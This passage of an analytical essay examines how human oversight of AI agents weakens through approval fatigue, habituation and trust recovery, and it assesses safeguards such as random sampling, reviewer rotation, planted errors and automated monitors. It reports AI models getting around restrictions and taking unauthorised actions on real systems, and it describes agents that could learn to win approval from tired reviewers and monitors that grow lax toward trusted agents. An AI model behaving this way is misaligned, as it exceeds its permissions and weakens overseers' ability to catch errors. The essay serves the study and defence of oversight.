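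The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Still, these problems probably don't fully explain a figure as low as 13.6 percent.

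People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When they decided case by case, they approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task and stopped the other 60 percent. Each person encountered seven such actions, which may have kept them alert, much as people watch less reliable automation more closely. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the better result.

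How visible an error is also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify more. The researchers say it remained unclear whether this renewed scrutiny lasts beyond the immediate failure.

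Even an operator who resolves to be careful may lack the information to do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Scrutiny may not carry over from one part of the job to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little research has examined whether careful reviewers of an agent's code are equally careful when they approve its actions. A developer who finds a bug may read the next piece of code more carefully and still approve commands without reading them. Bahner and colleagues found a similar gap among students they had exposed to missed alarms.

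### How supervision changes over months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

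Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on. Developers updated all four main agents during the period, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

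In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in when necessary.

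That may be right, but an interruption is not always a caught error. People gave missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of interruptions, and in another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. A steadily rising average can also hide sharp changes in individuals, for example if every user withdrew approval after an error and restored it a week later, but at different times.

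Of the studies here, only Yu and colleagues' follows the same people for months, and it doesn't identify when a reviewer noticed an error. The evidence from real use is therefore consistent with scrutiny fading as people gain experience, but it can't show how much noticing an error restores scrutiny or for how long.

### Does recovery follow the count or the clock?

In the life-support simulator, it took roughly 20 correct diagnoses, over about two hours, to make up for one failure. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so an agent could complete 20 turns in 15 minutes, and a turn can include several actions. If trust recovers with the number of successes, the operator could return to old habits within those 15 minutes. If it recovers with elapsed time, it would take two hours, during which the agent could complete 160 turns.

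The counting learner described earlier changes its estimate only in response to outcomes, not the passage of time. Yu and colleagues found some support for this pattern. For each of 343 reviewers, they estimated how approval varied with the number of reviews completed and with the date. Approval rose with the number of reviews for 65 percent of reviewers, while the date made little difference on average. However, each person's review count rises as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The analysis also concerns gradual change rather than recovery after a failure.

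An operator who counts successes should not count every action equally. Twenty successful file searches are little evidence that the agent won't delete the wrong folder. Twenty steps within one task may also depend on the same assumption, so together they might be no better evidence than one correct diagnosis. An operator who counted only completed tasks of a similar kind would regain trust much more slowly than one who counted every action. Nobody seems to have tested which method people use.

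When an agent works faster, extra checking also stops being worthwhile sooner. In the earlier example, where one error was as bad as making 100 checks, checking stayed worthwhile for 197 successes after one failure. Those successes would take nearly 20 hours at one diagnosis every six minutes, but only about two and a half hours at one turn every 45 seconds. A short burst of checking can therefore be reasonable, as long as the successes are real and relevant.

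Unchecked actions undermine that condition. Suppose an agent gets 5 of every 100 actions wrong, and the operator checks 20 at random and finds one error on average. If the operator treats the 80 unchecked actions as successes, the agent seems 99 percent reliable, although the checked actions alone give the correct figure of 95 percent. If the operator checks only 10, the apparent reliability rises to 99.5 percent. Checking less makes the agent look better, which seems to justify checking even less. Some errors are obvious without a check, for example because they break a program, but the operator gets no feedback on the rest. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who got no feedback kept relying on an adviser that was always wrong.

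Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if developers use approvals as evidence of success in training, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. They present this as a risk they have not observed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners grant permissions, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

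### When a new version arrives

An update can fix the error the operator remembers or introduce a new one, so past failures and successes both become weaker evidence. If the counting learner gives each old case a tenth of its original weight after an update, a record of 200 cases counts as only 20, and the next failure lowers the estimate more than nine times as far as it would have with the full record. A strong reaction to a new version's first error can therefore be justified even after a long good record.

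People may instead keep judging an aid by its earlier record. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. They first got used to the aid at either 75 or 90 percent reliability. Over the next 100 cases, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, without any announcement, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined. By the end, they had an even chance of reporting a drop of about 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75 percent, but the drop had to be about 4.6 points if it had started at 90 percent.

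The 90 percent aid's decline should have been easier to notice, because a five-point drop increases its errors by half but the 75 percent aid's errors by only a fifth. However, people using the 75 percent aid were also quicker to report a decline that had not happened. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31 percent chance of making such a false report with the 75 percent aid, compared with 9 percent with the 90 percent aid. A good record seems to make people less suspicious in general, so they make fewer false reports but take longer to recognize a real decline. An operator who knows that the agent has changed at least has a reason to start a new record of its performance.

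### Two pauses in 2026

In 2026, two AI developers paused some work with their own models after noticing failures, then partly resumed it. These cases illustrate how an organisation can set conditions for relying on a system again. They don't measure anyone's trust, because companies have commercial and public reasons for such decisions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Staff then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the result would not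 be.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI therefore based its decision to resume on a test and not simply on a quiet period, but the test covered kinds of failure it already knew about. The company later reported several weeks without serious circumvention and said it was reducing unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. A few weeks without serious incidents are weak evidence about rare failures, whether a company or an individual operator is relying on them.

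Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded after its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training environments. It resumed the tests with stricter isolation and monitoring. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the same partial resumption, based on the company's account.

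People can still misjudge problems when formal conditions are in place. During an earlier freeze, in April, Anthropic required every repaired training environment to pass a new review before use. But its human reviewers dismissed some correct automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

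On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of tasks involving another group of models would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such severe problems, and said it had added tests for these behaviours.

### Safeguards that don't depend on trust

An organisation could fix its rate of checking in advance according to the stakes, for example by requiring a person to review every irreversible action and a random sample of the rest. Anthropic used Claude to classify agents' actions through its public API and estimated that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, reviewing every irreversible action and 5 percent of the others would take about 58 reviews per 1,000 actions. The sample would miss most ordinary errors, but it would give a fair estimate of how often they occur,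 because nobody would count unchecked actions as successes.

Reviewing every action an agent takes could be less safe than reviewing a selected few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. In an invented example, five of the 500 actions are dangerous, and the selective system sends three of those five to the reviewer. A fresh reviewer who catches 80 percent of the dangerous actions they see would stop an average of 2.4. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 actions and catches 20 percent of the dangerous ones would stop an average of one.

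A fixed checking rate ensures that checks happen, but not that the person pays attention. Manual approval is already a checking rate of 100 percent, and Anthropic's testers still missed most of the dangerous commands. Rules that users write in advance may not solve the problem either. In the initial sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, such policies stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, though only 16 people were in the policy group.

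Mitchell and colleagues propose testing operators' attention directly by inserting known errors into an agent's output and using missed ones to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. Anthropic's experiment shows that a planted command can reveal poor detection, but it did not test whether planting errors regularly improves detection. The best evidence that it might is indirect and comes from the life-support students who caught more missed alarms after experiencing some in training. Planted errors could give operators that experience repeatedly, if someone tells them afterwards what they missed and that the error was not the agent's own. Otherwise, the planted errors could make a good agent seem unreliable and lead operators to underuse it.

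A few planted errors are not enough to judge one reviewer. Someone who catches 90 percent of errors would miss at least one of five planted errors 41 percent of the time, so a single miss is a poor reason for retraining. Operators may also learn to recognise planted errors rather than real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to improve their measured performance instead of their oversight.

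Rotating reviewers and separating roles require less measurement. Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how many of an agent's changes any one person reviews and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the work. These proposals fit the evidence that scrutiny fades, but neither paper tested them. A newly rotated reviewer may also know less about how the agent fails.

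Automated checks have the strongest direct evidence, although most of it comes from a company that sells them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to its testers, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Among real sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 2.4 percent of those using the check contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 6.3 percent of those using manual approval. Users chose their own method, so this gap may partly reflect differences in their work.

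An AI monitor could also come to trust the agent it watches. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), more capable models checked a teammate with a good record roughly 60 to 85 percent less when they could remember that record than when they couldn't. After a failure, their trust returned more slowly than it had first formed. A monitor that sees the current task but not the agent's past record should avoid building up this trust.

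Automating the checks doesn't entirely remove the operator's problem. Claude Code returns to manual approval when Anthropic's check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The cases left for people may then be rarer and harder than the ones they used to approve, and people will have had less recent practice at judging them.
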